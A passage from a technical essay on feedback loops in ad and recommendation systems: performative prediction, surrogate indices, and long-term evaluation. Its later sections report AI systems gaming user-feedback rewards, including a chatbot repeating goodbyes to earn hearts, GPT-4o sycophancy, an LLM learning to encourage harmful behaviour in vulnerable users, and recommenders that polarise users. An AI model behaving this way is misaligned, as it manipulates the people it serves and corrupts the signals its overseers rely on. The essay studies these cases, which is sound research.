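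The convergence result requires small changes in the model to have small effects on the data. Reserves violate this, because a tiny change in an ad's score can remove the ad from the page. Somani and colleagues cite a 2012 warning by Brendan McMahan and Omkar Muralidharan that recalibrating scores on winning ads can cause a cycle, because the new scores change which ads win.

Suppose a model gives one click-rate estimate to a group of ads. Half have $2 bids and an 8% click rate, and half have $1 bids and a 2% click rate. An ad's score is its bid times the estimate, and it must meet a reserve of 0.06 to be shown. With an estimate of 8%, all the ads qualify and the group's click rate is 5%. Retraining lowers the estimate to 5%, so the $1 ads score 0.05 and drop out. The remaining ads have an 8% click rate, so the next retraining restores the estimate to 8% and the $1 ads return. This cycle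 repeats indefinitely, even though users' behavior stays the same.

The publisher can dampen the cycle by training on all its past data instead of only the latest. If each round counts equally, the estimate settles near 6%, the level at which the $1 ads just qualify. These ads appear in about two thirds of the rounds, and the click rate averages 6%.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a general result of this kind for learning methods that guarantee *no regret*, meaning that their average loss eventually gets about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The collection of models that such a method produces is stable on average, and the proof assumes nothing about how people respond. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, computing it can be intractable if people respond strongly.

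This result makes a runaway loop less of a worry, but its guarantee is weaker than it may seem. In the example, the estimate of 6% is wrong in every round, since the actual click rate is always 5% or 8%. The guarantee also compares models only on data that the publisher has already collected, so it doesn't rule out that a different model would have led to better ads and more clicks. Farina and Perdomo point out that, in the worst cases, a stable model has the highest loss of all.

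### Retraining while users remember

So far, the data have depended only on the model in use, but search users also remember the ads that earlier models chose. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory so that each new distribution of data also depends on the previous one. In one version,

d_t = (1 − δ) d_{t−1} + δ D(θ_t)

where d_t is the distribution in round t and δ is the share of behaviour that adjusts to the current model. This has the same form as the fading-memory rule for anticipated relevance. A stable outcome is now a pair, consisting of a distribution that stays the same as long as the model does, and a model with the lowest loss on that distribution.

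Memory slows the rise in click rate in the earlier example. With δ = 0.2, the rate still rises from 0.06 toward 0.10, but it takes 20 rounds instead of three to reach 0.095.

In other cases memory can stop retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues give an example where the next outcome is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so the next outcome becomes 1 plus 2ε times the last one, and the process converges only if ε is below one half. Their general condition for convergence is ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which is stricter than the condition without memory.

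Search users probably don't meet this condition. Since β is never smaller than γ, ε has to be below one half. Under the fading-memory version, this means that people must replace more than half of their old behaviour between one retraining and the next. At the learning rate used earlier, someone who sees three pages with ads a day keeps 94% of their old expectation from one day to the next, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a publisher that retrains daily. Retraining might still converge, as it does in the click example with δ = 0.2, which also fails the condition.

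Brown and colleagues also considered waiting for people's behavior to settle before each retraining. They used credit records from 18,357 people to simulate loan applicants in three groups that learned about new models at different speeds. Retraining without waiting always settled in less time, but waiting required fewer retrainings unless applicants reacted very strongly. A search engine might have to wait months, and by then its click model would be out of date for other reasons.

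Their version is closer to remembered relevance than the original theory is, but it mixes old and new *clicking behaviour*. With search ads, a change in the ads affects clicks at once and only expectations lag behind. A model of search ads would therefore have to carry users' expectations from round to round, and the publisher can't observe those directly. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) instead carries forward the mix of groups in the population, which changes according to how accurate the model is for each group. That approach would be better suited to modelling users who leave than users who stay and grow distrustful.

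### Strong feedback and outside changes

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies what happens when a model's influence is too strong for ordinary retraining to converge. He assumes that each outcome also has a component the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of an ad. In the click example, that component is the 0.05.

When the click rate was 0.05 plus 1.5 times the prediction, the predictions kept growing with each retraining. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. If the penalty halves every retrained prediction, predictions that start at 0.06 rise to 0.07, then 0.0775, and approach 0.10. But when the prediction is 0.10, the true click rate is 0.20, twice as high.

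This may not matter for a system that only ranks items. In an ad auction, halving every estimate would leave the order unchanged but push some good ads below the reserve price. If the strength of the feedback varies between ads, the penalty shrinks their estimates unequally and can also change their order.

Hardt also found a shortcut for an unchanging environment. If successive predictions are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, the second step is half the size of the first, and a publisher can use that ratio to calculate the stable value of 0.10 without more retraining. But advertising conditions rarely stay the same for long enough. If a seasonal rise in shopping made the last figure 0.092, the same calculation would give 0.11. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that change both because of the model and for outside reasons, and gives conditions under which retraining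 keeps up with those changes.

Real ad systems violate several of the assumptions behind these results at once:

| Assumption | What happens in an ad system | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the model have small effects on the data | An ad that falls just below the reserve disappears | Averaging over models, as in Farina and Perdomo |
| Every kind of case appears in the data under every model | Ads that never appear collect no clicks | Exploration |
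| The data depend only on the current model | Users' expectations take weeks or months to adjust | Results that allow for memory, from Brown and colleagues and from Farina and Perdomo |
| People respond to a given model in the same way at all times | Seasons, new advertisers and new page designs change the response | The approach of Lee and Zrnic, within limits |
| The loss curves upwards sharply enough everywhere | Log loss, a common choice for click models, can be nearly flat | A penalty on large parameters |
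| Only one learner adapts | Advertisers adjust their bids in response to the publisher | Farina and Perdomo's extension to several learners |

The missing ads may be the most serious of these problems. Hardt concludes that retraining will eventually favour good items even if display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%. That conclusion relies on every item continuing to appear in the data and on the model being flexible enough to recognise the good ones. Neither condition holds for Bottou's rings ad.

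Brown and colleagues also caution that an institution has no clear way to check whether people respond to its models according to a fixed rule, let alone how strongly. A publisher can more easily compare its system with a simple alternative. In Bottou's example, a small group of pages with random ads would have had a click rate of 4%, compared with 3.25% for the retrained model, so the publisher would have known that something was wrong.

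## Other ways to model long-run user reactions

The quasi-static formula replaces each user's history with one number and describes only the settled state. Researchers have developed several other ways to predict long-run behaviour, mostly for recommendation systems, marketplaces and job training. The stricter relevance threshold from the earlier examples is a useful test for these methods. The threshold immediately reduces clicks by 0.002 per page, then adds 0.003 after users have learned to expect better ads. The publisher should therefore adopt it, even though a short experiment would show a loss.

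### Expectations as a hidden state

A publisher can include the user's history in the model by treating the user's expectation as a *hidden state*, which changes with every page and which the publisher can only infer from behaviour. The publisher then needs a rule for choosing the threshold on each page. It can search for the rule that produces the most clicks over time using *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that learn such rules by trial and error.

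Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, built a small model of this kind for a recommendation system. It has two types of item. "Choc" is immediately appealing but lowers satisfaction, and "Kale" is less appealing but raises it. Satisfaction s follows

p_{t+1} = βp_t + 1 after Kale, or βp_t − 1 after Choc

s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp))

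where p is a running score of past recommendations, β sets how slowly the score fades, and τ sets how strongly satisfaction responds to it. Average engagement is s times the item's appeal, which is 8 for Choc and 2 for Kale.

With the values used in the paper's experiments (β = 0.9 and τ = 0.25), a system that only recommends Choc ends up with engagement of about 0.6 per recommendation, and one that only recommends Kale gets about 1.8. Repeating two Kales followed by one Choc gives about 2.9. Kale is the better choice when satisfaction is low, and Choc is better when it is high. The equivalent for search ads would be a stricter threshold for people who have come to distrust ads and a looser one for people who still trust them, instead of a single threshold for everyone.

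Learning such a rule from clicks is very hard, as the threshold example shows. Applying the stricter threshold to one page loses 0.002 clicks on that page but raises the user's expectation by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The higher expectation adds 0.00006 clicks on the next page and slightly less on each page after that. These additions total 0.003 clicks, which is more than the initial loss. If the publisher changed one page per user and counted clicks on that page and the next 200, it would need about 320 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

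Mladenov and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms. A system's choices can affect a user's state over 10,000 to 100,000 steps, but the long-term effect of any single recommendation is tiny compared with differences in immediate reward. The system also has to summarise the user's past to estimate their hidden state. If the summary leaves out something important, the system can't distinguish good choices from bad ones, however much data it has.

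Their remedy is *advantage amplification*. The *advantage* in a given state is how much more the best choice yields over time than the second-best one. If the system must hold each choice for k steps, the small advantages add up while the noise grows more slowly. When the publisher holds the stricter threshold for 100 pages, the gain is about 0.1 clicks per user instead of 0.001, and the experiment needs only about 44,000 users in each group.

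The drawback is that the system can't change its mind in the meantime. Mladenov and colleagues proved that the resulting loss is at most

2kL/(1 − γ)

where L limits how much the value of a choice can change in one step, and γ is the *discount factor*, the weight given to a reward one step later. This guarantee is loose. With k = 100 and γ = 0.999, it allows a loss of about 570 clicks in the threshold example, although the user's discounted clicks only add up to about 100. The actual loss there is zero, because the stricter threshold is always the better choice.

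The discount factor alone can also determine whether the system accepts the stricter threshold. With γ = 0.99, which the paper used in some of its experiments, a click 69 pages ahead counts half as much as one now. The later clicks from a page with the stricter threshold are then worth slightly less than the 0.002 lost by using it, so the system would reject the change. With γ = 0.999, they are worth almost 0.0029, so the system would accept it.

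In simulations with noisy estimates of satisfaction, holding each choice for a few steps improved results by up to almost a factor of two. Mladenov and colleagues also tried penalizing the system whenever it switched. This is more flexible, because the system can still switch when the expected benefit outweighs the penalty, whereas a system committed to a threshold for 100 pages can't respond to a sudden wave of spam. But the penalty helped less, and setting it too high gave worse results than having none. The simulated users followed the model's equations, so the results don't show whether real users behave this way.

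### Short-term stand-ins

A publisher that can't wait for users to adjust can look for a short-term measure that predicts the long-term result. Bottou and colleagues did this on Bing when they tuned the mainline reserve together with a *squashing exponent*, a power to which the system raises an ad's estimated click probability before multiplying it by the bid. An exponent below 1 gives the bid more influence.

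They varied both settings at random over four weeks and 12 million pages. For each cluster of queries, they looked for the settings that gave advertisers the most value, subject to a cap on the average number of mainline ads across all queries. They chose advertiser value instead of revenue because a publisher can raise revenue by raising prices, which advertisers will eventually react to. The cap was meant to protect users from too many ads.

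Such a cap doesn't settle whether to adopt the stricter threshold. Removing weak ads keeps the publisher under the cap, but further reductions below the cap count for nothing, so only the lost clicks matter. The publisher could lower the cap, but it would have to know how much each ad reduces users' goodwill. If the stricter threshold removes 0.04 ads and loses 0.002 clicks per page, it is worth adopting only if each removed ad brings back more than 0.05 clicks through users' later behaviour. Ratings from human judges measure relevance directly. But to weigh 0.05 more relevance against 0.002 fewer clicks, the publisher needs to know how many clicks a unit of relevance is worth, which is ∂Y/∂ḡ again.

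Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to learn such exchange rates from data. It uses two datasets. The first is an experiment with short-term outcomes S, such as clicks, relevance ratings and return visits in the first two weeks. The second contains the same short-term outcomes and a long-term outcome Y, such as click yield six months later, but nobody needs to have recorded who received the treatment. The *surrogate index* is the average long-term outcome for people with given short-term outcomes and background characteristics X:

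μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The analyst learns μ from the second dataset, calculates it for everyone in the experiment, and compares the treatment and control groups.

This gives the right answer under three conditions:

1. The assignment of the treatment is as good as random once the analyst accounts for background characteristics.
2. The short-term outcomes carry the whole long-term effect. For two people with the same S and X, knowing which one received the treatment doesn't help predict Y. This is *surrogacy*.
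3. The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in both datasets. This is *comparability*.

Athey and colleagues showed that these conditions can't be tested with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Testing them requires at least one long experiment.

For a job-training programme in California, six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits were enough to come close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months, and after the first month the two estimates were not detectably different. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so the choice and weighting of the short-term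 measures can matter a lot.

Athey and colleagues include an advertising example among their failure cases. Suppose the older data come from informative ads, where clicks are often followed by purchases. An analyst who uses clicks as the only surrogate will then predict too many purchases from a clickbait ad. Adding the time people spend on the advertiser's site as a second surrogate would reduce the error. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses a different failure, in which something unobserved affects both short-term and long-term outcomes. For example, a keen shopper clicks a lot both this week and next year, but the early clicks don't cause the later ones.

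The stricter threshold would make the index's prediction wrong even without clickbait or confounding, because it stays in place after the test. Suppose the publisher could measure each user's expected relevance after two weeks, or 42 pages. It would have risen by about 0.029. In the older data, the threshold never changed, so a user whose expectation was temporarily 0.029 above normal had drifted back to normal six months later. The index would therefore predict no lasting change in expectations. But under the stricter threshold the ads stay better, and the expectation rises by another 0.021. Surrogacy fails here even if the user's state is measured perfectly, because the treatment keeps acting on that state.

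*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* notes that earlier work often used surrogates to estimate the long-term effects of *short-term* treatments, such as job training, and proposes a framework for treatments that last. A 2026 workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities still listed permanent changes as an open problem (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026).

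Workshop participants were fairly unworried about long-term effects in general. They thought the short-run effect on the metric of interest is often hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-run effect, and rarely has the wrong sign. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Participants also suspected that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make better stories.

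However, they named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions, and a relevance threshold is such a change. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after one month but less active after two years.

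### Logs and past experiments

Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, allow the short-term outcomes to miss part of the long-term effect. They write the expected long-term outcome as

q(x, a, s) = g(x, s) + h(x, a, s)

where x is the context, a is the system's action and s is the short-term outcome. The first part, g, is what the short-term outcome can predict. The second part, h, is whatever else the action contributes. Surrogacy amounts to assuming that h is zero.

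The method estimates g by importance sampling, with weights based on how common each short-term outcome would be under the new system. It estimates h with a prediction model trained on the log.

Suppose that 40% of users click an ad in their first week under the old threshold. They average 12 clicks over the following months, while everyone else averages 5, so the overall average is 7.8. The stricter threshold reduces the share of early clickers to 38%. Reweighting the log gives 0.38 × 12 + 0.62 × 5 = 7.66, an apparent loss. But if users with the same first-week behaviour later click 0.3 more times on average because they saw better ads, the true average is 7.96. A surrogate method would miss this increase of 0.3 because it comes from the action itself, not from a change in first-week behaviour.

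The estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the prediction model correctly gives the *differences* between actions for users with the same context and short-term outcomes, even if its overall level is wrong. In simulations with 1,000 records and a moderate violation of surrogacy, its mean squared error was 71% lower than the surrogate approach's. Saito and colleagues also tested three recommendation policies on about four million users of a music-streaming platform, using behaviour in the first week to predict streams in the third. The next-best method had a mean squared error 9% to 15% higher. This is a real improvement, but three weeks is much shorter than the months that search users need to react.

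For the stricter threshold, it is hard to choose what counts as an action. If an action is the choice made for a single page, its effect on one user's clicks six months later is practically zero, so the publisher can learn nothing from the log. If an action is the threshold applied to a user for six months, some users must already have had the stricter one, which means the publisher has already run the long experiment it hoped to avoid. The method also assumes comparability, which seasonal changes can violate.

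*Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (2024) tries to estimate a new policy's long-run effects by combining a short trial of the policy with historical data on related tasks. A search engine might, for example, use data from similar threshold changes in other countries.

Each past experiment can also serve as a data point. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 long experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. For each new experiment, their method finds past ones whose daily effects followed a similar pattern early on, and fits a regression to them to predict the late effect. They used effects from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. The method doesn't need to assume surrogacy, because the treatments in the past experiments were still running after day 19 and the regression can therefore account for the effect of continuing treatment.

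This approach could give the right answer about the threshold. In the 70-page test described earlier, the effect averaged −0.0012 over the first half and −0.0001 over the second. If past changes had followed the same learning curve at the same speed, the regression would predict a long-run effect equal to the second figure plus about 0.97 times the improvement between the two halves. This gives the correct value, +0.001, and the publisher doesn't have to define or measure expectations. Google's finding that one learning speed fitted ten different changes makes the assumption of a shared learning curve more plausible for search ads.

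But the past experiments have to be similar to the new one. If most of them tested new features whose appeal wore off, the regression would fit the wrong pattern. Sigerson and colleagues add that few platforms have enough relevant long experiments, and that teams tend to stop experiments early when the results look bad. The collection is therefore likely to lack experiments on quality improvements that lose clicks at first.

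They also warn about shared noise. If the treatment group happens to contain more users who click often, both its early and its late effects will look too high. A regression across many experiments will then show a relationship even if none of the treatments had any effect. One solution is to split each experiment's users in two, then measure early effects in one half and late effects in the other. Hartog and colleagues checked their predictions against measured effects on day 55, so shared noise may account for part of the accuracy. They also compared their method only with surrogate methods that use group averages, so their results don't show that it beats a surrogate index built from individual data.

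### Small random changes at equilibrium

Wager and Xu's method, described earlier, is the closest to quasi-static analysis. It makes tiny random changes to freelance suppliers' pay, and it works because the suppliers affect one another only through the number of them who are working, which the platform can count.

Wager and Xu compared this with changing everyone's pay from one day to the next. In a simulation, that also led to a reasonable estimate of the best payment, but it cost much more because the platform had to try some very bad payments. Differences between days, such as the weather, can also hide the effect of small changes. A publisher that compared clicks before and after changing its threshold would have the same problem if Christmas shopping affected clicks in only one of the two periods.

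The method doesn't carry over directly to search ads, because the feedback there works through each user's expectations, which the publisher can't count. Wager and Xu also assume that conditions on one day don't affect later days, so their suppliers have nothing like a user's memory of past ads. If the publisher perturbed the threshold page by page, it would measure only the direct effect, −0.002, and wrongly reject the change.

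However, search users are easier to experiment on than the suppliers. In the simplest version of the 2012 model, a user's expectation depends only on the ads that this user has seen, so the publisher can vary the threshold by user instead of by page. It could make the threshold half a step stricter for half of the users and half a step looser for the rest, and keep these settings for months. Each group would settle at its own level of expectation, and the difference in click yield would be +0.001, the full long-run effect on users. If click rates vary between people as much as in the earlier priming example, the publisher would need about 55,000 users in each group, with 90 pages counted for each user after expectations have settled.

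The average threshold across all users would stay the same, so advertisers would have little reason to change their bids, and a click model trained on everyone's clicks would hardly change. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the estimate leaves out the effects of changes in bids and in the click model. The experiment would still take months, and cookie loss and personalisation would cause the same problems as in a priming experiment.

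### Simulated users

A publisher might hope to avoid the wait by simulating its users. The simulated users in Mladenov and colleagues follow two short equations, but a language model could simulate users more realistically. The publisher would give the model a person's interests and a history of the ads they had seen, show it a results page, and ask what the person would click. Simulating six months of searches this way could take a few minutes.

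A good way to validate such a simulator would be to test it against a long experiment whose results the language model has never seen. The simulated users would see the same months of ads as the real users, and the publisher would check whether both groups' clicks changed in the same direction, by the same amount and at the same speed. Matching real clicks on individual pages would not be enough. The learned effect in the threshold example is 0.003 clicks on a base of 0.10, and a simulator could miss it and still predict ordinary clicks well.

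Simulating users with language models may be difficult for two reasons. The models learn largely from what people write, and what people say about ads is, as noted earlier, a poor guide to what they do. The designers also have to decide how much of their history simulated users remember. If they decide this without evidence, they are effectively choosing the learning rate λ, which is one of the quantities the publisher wanted to estimate.

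### When one parameter per user is enough

Each approach has to hold something fixed, and this largely determines what it concludes about the stricter threshold.

| Approach | What it holds fixed | Conclusion about the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-static formula | How strongly clicks respond to expected relevance | Adopt it if the measured slope is above 0.04 |
| Hidden state | The rules by which ads change the state and the state changes clicks | Adopt it if the discount factor is above about 0.990 |
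| Cap on mainline ads | The number of ads that users will tolerate | Depends on the cap |
| Surrogate index | The link between short-term and long-term outcomes | Unreliable, because the threshold stays in place |
| Long-term off-policy evaluation | The link between actions, short-term outcomes and long-term outcomes | Reliable only if some users have already lived with it |
| Regression on past experiments | The way early effects develop into late ones | Adopt it, if the past experiments were similar |
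| Small random changes by page | Users' expectations | Reject it |
| Small random changes by user | Advertisers' bids and the shared click model | Adopt it |

A single parameter per user is enough if the publisher wants one threshold for everyone and cares more about the total number of clicks than about when they arrive. It can also work for a change that ends before users' expectations settle. Suppose the stricter threshold runs for 90 pages, or a month at three pages a day. Each user makes about 0.036 fewer clicks during that month but about 0.126 more afterwards, while they still expect good ads. The total gain is 0.09 clicks, or 0.001 per page, as the formula predicts. A publisher that judged each month separately would see a loss in the first and credit the later gain to whatever threshold came next.

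The total is correct in this example because clicks rise linearly with expected relevance, and good and bad ads affect expectations equally. If one visit to a spam site does lasting damage, or if the publisher wants to adjust the threshold to each user's current trust, the publisher needs a model that tracks the user's state over time. If users learn separately about ad relevance, the number of ads and landing page quality, the model needs more than one parameter.

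The publisher can test for this with two priming experiments, one that shows users less relevant ads and one that sends them to worse landing pages. If a relevance score that covers both ads and landing pages can predict the two results with the same slope, there is little reason to add another parameter. The slopes don't have to match exactly, because the publisher's decision changes only when the estimate crosses 0.04. A more detailed model that lowered the estimate from 0.060 to 0.055 wouldn't change the decision, but one that lowered it to 0.035 would reverse it.

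## What a learning system gains by changing users' expectations

A publisher that understands how its users react can let a learning algorithm choose its settings, but it must first decide what the algorithm should maximise. The objective could be clicks with users' expectations held fixed, clicks once expectations reach equilibrium, or total clicks while expectations adjust. The same change can raise one of these measures and lower another, and each measure rewards the algorithm differently for altering what users expect.

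### Three ways to count the same clicks

The stricter threshold in the running example loses clicks at first and gains them later. A looser threshold does the reverse. It adds 0.002 clicks per page at once and eventually costs 0.003, as users learn to expect worse ads. With expectations closing 2% of the gap per page, the change in click yield after n pages is

0.002 − 0.003 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

As with the stricter threshold, the effect on clicks changes from a gain to a loss after about 54 pages. By then the gain totals about 0.046 clicks per user, and the later losses don't cancel it until about page 141.

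| Objective | Formula | Effect of the looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks with expectations held fixed | Y(θ, ḡ), with ḡ as it is today | Gain of 0.002 per page |
| Clicks at equilibrium | Y(θ, G(θ)) | Loss of 0.001 per page |
| Total clicks along the way | Sum of Y(θ, ḡ_t) over T pages | Gain if T is below about 141, loss if it is above |

A learning system judged over fewer than 141 pages per user will therefore choose worse ads, even if it measures clicks perfectly. A user who sees one page with ads a week takes 2.7 years to reach page 141, so almost any practical test on such users will favour the looser threshold.

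The errors can also add up. Suppose the publisher tests looser settings one step at a time on a fixed group of users, for 90 pages each, and keeps every step that gains clicks. If all the steps have the same effect, each test shows a gain of about 0.0004 clicks per page, but after ten steps the click yield eventually settles at 0.090 instead of 0.100.

Bottou and colleagues proposed a learning rule that picks the setting with the highest *lower* confidence bound, so that a setting with little data in the log can't be chosen by luck. The rule would still choose the looser threshold, because both bounds are calculated as if users don't react.

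Counting clicks over a longer period corrects the preference for worse ads, but stopping the count on a fixed date creates a new problem. The plan that maximizes counted clicks is then to use the stricter threshold until about 54 pages before the end and switch to the looser one. The switch gains the learner 0.046 clicks per user but lowers users' trust, and whoever runs the system next loses about 0.10 clicks per user while rebuilding it.

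The publisher can remove this incentive by crediting the learner for the expectations it leaves behind. One unit of expected relevance adds 0.06 clicks to the next page, and the effect shrinks by 2% with each page after that, for a total of 3 clicks. But the publisher would need priming experiments to estimate that figure.

### When the relevance measure becomes the target

Under the equilibrium objective, a learner gains from higher expectations only if measured relevance also rises. If the measure is sound, this protects users, because at equilibrium they expect exactly what they get and the learner gains nothing by misleading them. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on a relevance measure good enough to capture how past experience affects clicks.

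A learner makes that assumption less reliable, because it searches for settings that score well. Suppose it compares 100 settings that all deliver the same true relevance, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The setting with the highest measured relevance will typically appear to have raised relevance by 0.05, and the formula will predict an extra 0.003 clicks per page that users will never make. Rating more pages would reduce this error, but not the error caused by misleading ads that judges rate highly.

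Meta met a similar problem when it trained a chatbot on users' reactions. It built a model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji, and made the predictions part of the training reward (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). With a moderate weight on these predictions, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% in a live test, and helpfulness scores fell by 4%. With a heavier weight, the rate of hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness scores fell by 16%.

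Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the model learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavier one, which sometimes made the chatbot say goodbye again and again to someone who had typed gibberish. (The 9.7% is less certain than it looks. Its p-value of 0.034 treats a million prompts per group as independent, although Meta assigned users to groups.)

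Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But that link existed before anyone trained a model to collect hearts. A farewell that earns a heart and ends the conversation early may not make the user more likely to return.

OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, three days after releasing it, because the model had become too eager to please. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that small live tests had looked good, though some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off.

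The problem was obvious within days of the release, so the tests may not have been too short, although this looks like a case of judging a learner over too short a period. OpenAI concluded that its tests lacked the right signals. The ratings may not have been the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can be sycophantic before any feedback training, though other work disputes that evidence.

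### Learners that change people

These chatbots collected approval without necessarily changing anyone. Some researchers worry that a learner could also change people in ways that make them easier to predict or satisfy. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when this happens. An incentive to change users is *present* if changing them would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it given unlimited capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it wouldn't even then.

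Krueger and colleagues tested learners on a game in which each learner played against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point, much as a looser threshold gains clicks now and loses them later. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst fifth of the population with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, many learners now cooperated, although each still trained only on the current round.

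A publisher could build such an outer loop by accident. Its click model may learn from one page at a time, but if engineers keep the versions that did best over a quarter, they select for effects on users that the model does not include.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service where seeing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but readers' interests changed more and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

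Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a learner that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Partisan users in the simulation become keener on their own side's articles after seeing articles from the other side. The learner spent roughly the first quarter of its recommendations finding out a user's politics. It then recommended mostly articles from the opposing side, which few users clicked, and spent the second half collecting clicks from the users it had polarised. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, because it couldn't polarise them.

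A crude alternative, which recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most-clicked one, earned similar rewards. The learner therefore gained little by polarising people, but it learned to do so every time it was retrained.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a long-horizon recommender with a short-sighted one on simulated users. These users drift towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, and some tastes make their choices more predictable. The long-horizon system achieved engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But the same recommendations, valued by users' original tastes, scored −0.08 for the long-horizon system and 1.99 for the short-sighted one.

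The researchers designed all three simulations so that a learner could gain by changing people. The simulations show that standard learners can find and use such opportunities, but not how often they arise with real users.

Language models allow somewhat more realistic tests. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use, and 2% of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Each conversation lasted a single turn, so the model did not need a long horizon to learn this. In exploratory experiments with up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, though training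 was unstable.

An average such as G would barely change if only a small group of users were harmed. If relevance fell by 0.5 for users who account for 2% of pages, the average would fall by 0.01, and users' reactions would reduce clicks by 0.0006 per page. A learner that gained more than 0.0006 clicks per page by exploiting those users would treat the change as an improvement.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) studied a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. In simulated conversations, choosing replies only to make users agree raised the predicted chance of their returning by 1.47 percentage points. Choosing replies based on a mix of 26 signals, including insight and appreciation, raised it by 1.54 points. The simulated users showed less distress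 when the chatbot sought only agreement, but they also wrote shorter messages, so they were probably just disclosing less.

Flattery therefore looks almost as good as real help if the publisher counts only returns. Zhu and colleagues caution, however, that their simulation can be used to rank the options, but not to measure how much they differ.

Zhu and colleagues then tested a model trained on the 26-signal mix on about 6,700 real users for three weeks, while a similar number kept the existing model. With the new model, the share of people returning after a week was 2.6 percentage points higher, and users expressed more insight and positive feeling. This is good evidence that a system can aim at a longer-term result without obvious gaming. It is weaker evidence that people were better off, because a week is short and people can return to a chatbot out of dependence. Zhu and colleagues judged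 the agreement-only version and others like it too risky to test on vulnerable people.

### Why ignoring influence does not remove it

If a publisher keeps its learner short-sighted, the learner has no reason to change users but can still change them. The learner that treats expectations as fixed always chooses the looser threshold, which lowers users' trust, and it doesn't take that trust into account. Carroll and colleagues found in their simulation that the short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less far. They argue that choosing a recommender also means choosing how to influence its users.

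Influence can also be good for people. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning whose predictions turn out false because drivers brake in time. In search advertising, accurate expectations of ad quality help users decide when an ad is worth clicking.

Kasirzadeh and Evans don't make this distinction in their definition of user tampering. They define a system as exploiting tampering if it ever recommends something it wouldn't have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. If expectations count as preferences, a publisher that adopts the stricter threshold to earn users' trust meets the definition, because the threshold would only lose clicks if it didn't affect users' expectations.

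Users' expectations about ads, unlike their preferences, can be right or wrong, and the publisher can check them against the ads it delivers. Most of these simulations are about changes in people's politics or tastes, for which there is no similar check. Their results are therefore more worrying for news feeds than for relevance thresholds, although an ad system that profits from changing what people want would raise the same concern.

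### What the remedies cost

Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. The method largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation. Bing's page-by-page experiment had a similar effect because every user saw pages from several versions of the system.

For ads, this has a serious drawback: the version with the loosest threshold always looks best, because most of the clicks lost as a result are lost by other versions. Suppose ten versions share the same users equally and one loosens its threshold. That version gains 0.002 clicks on each of its own pages, but users eventually lose trust, and all ten versions then lose 0.0003 clicks per page.

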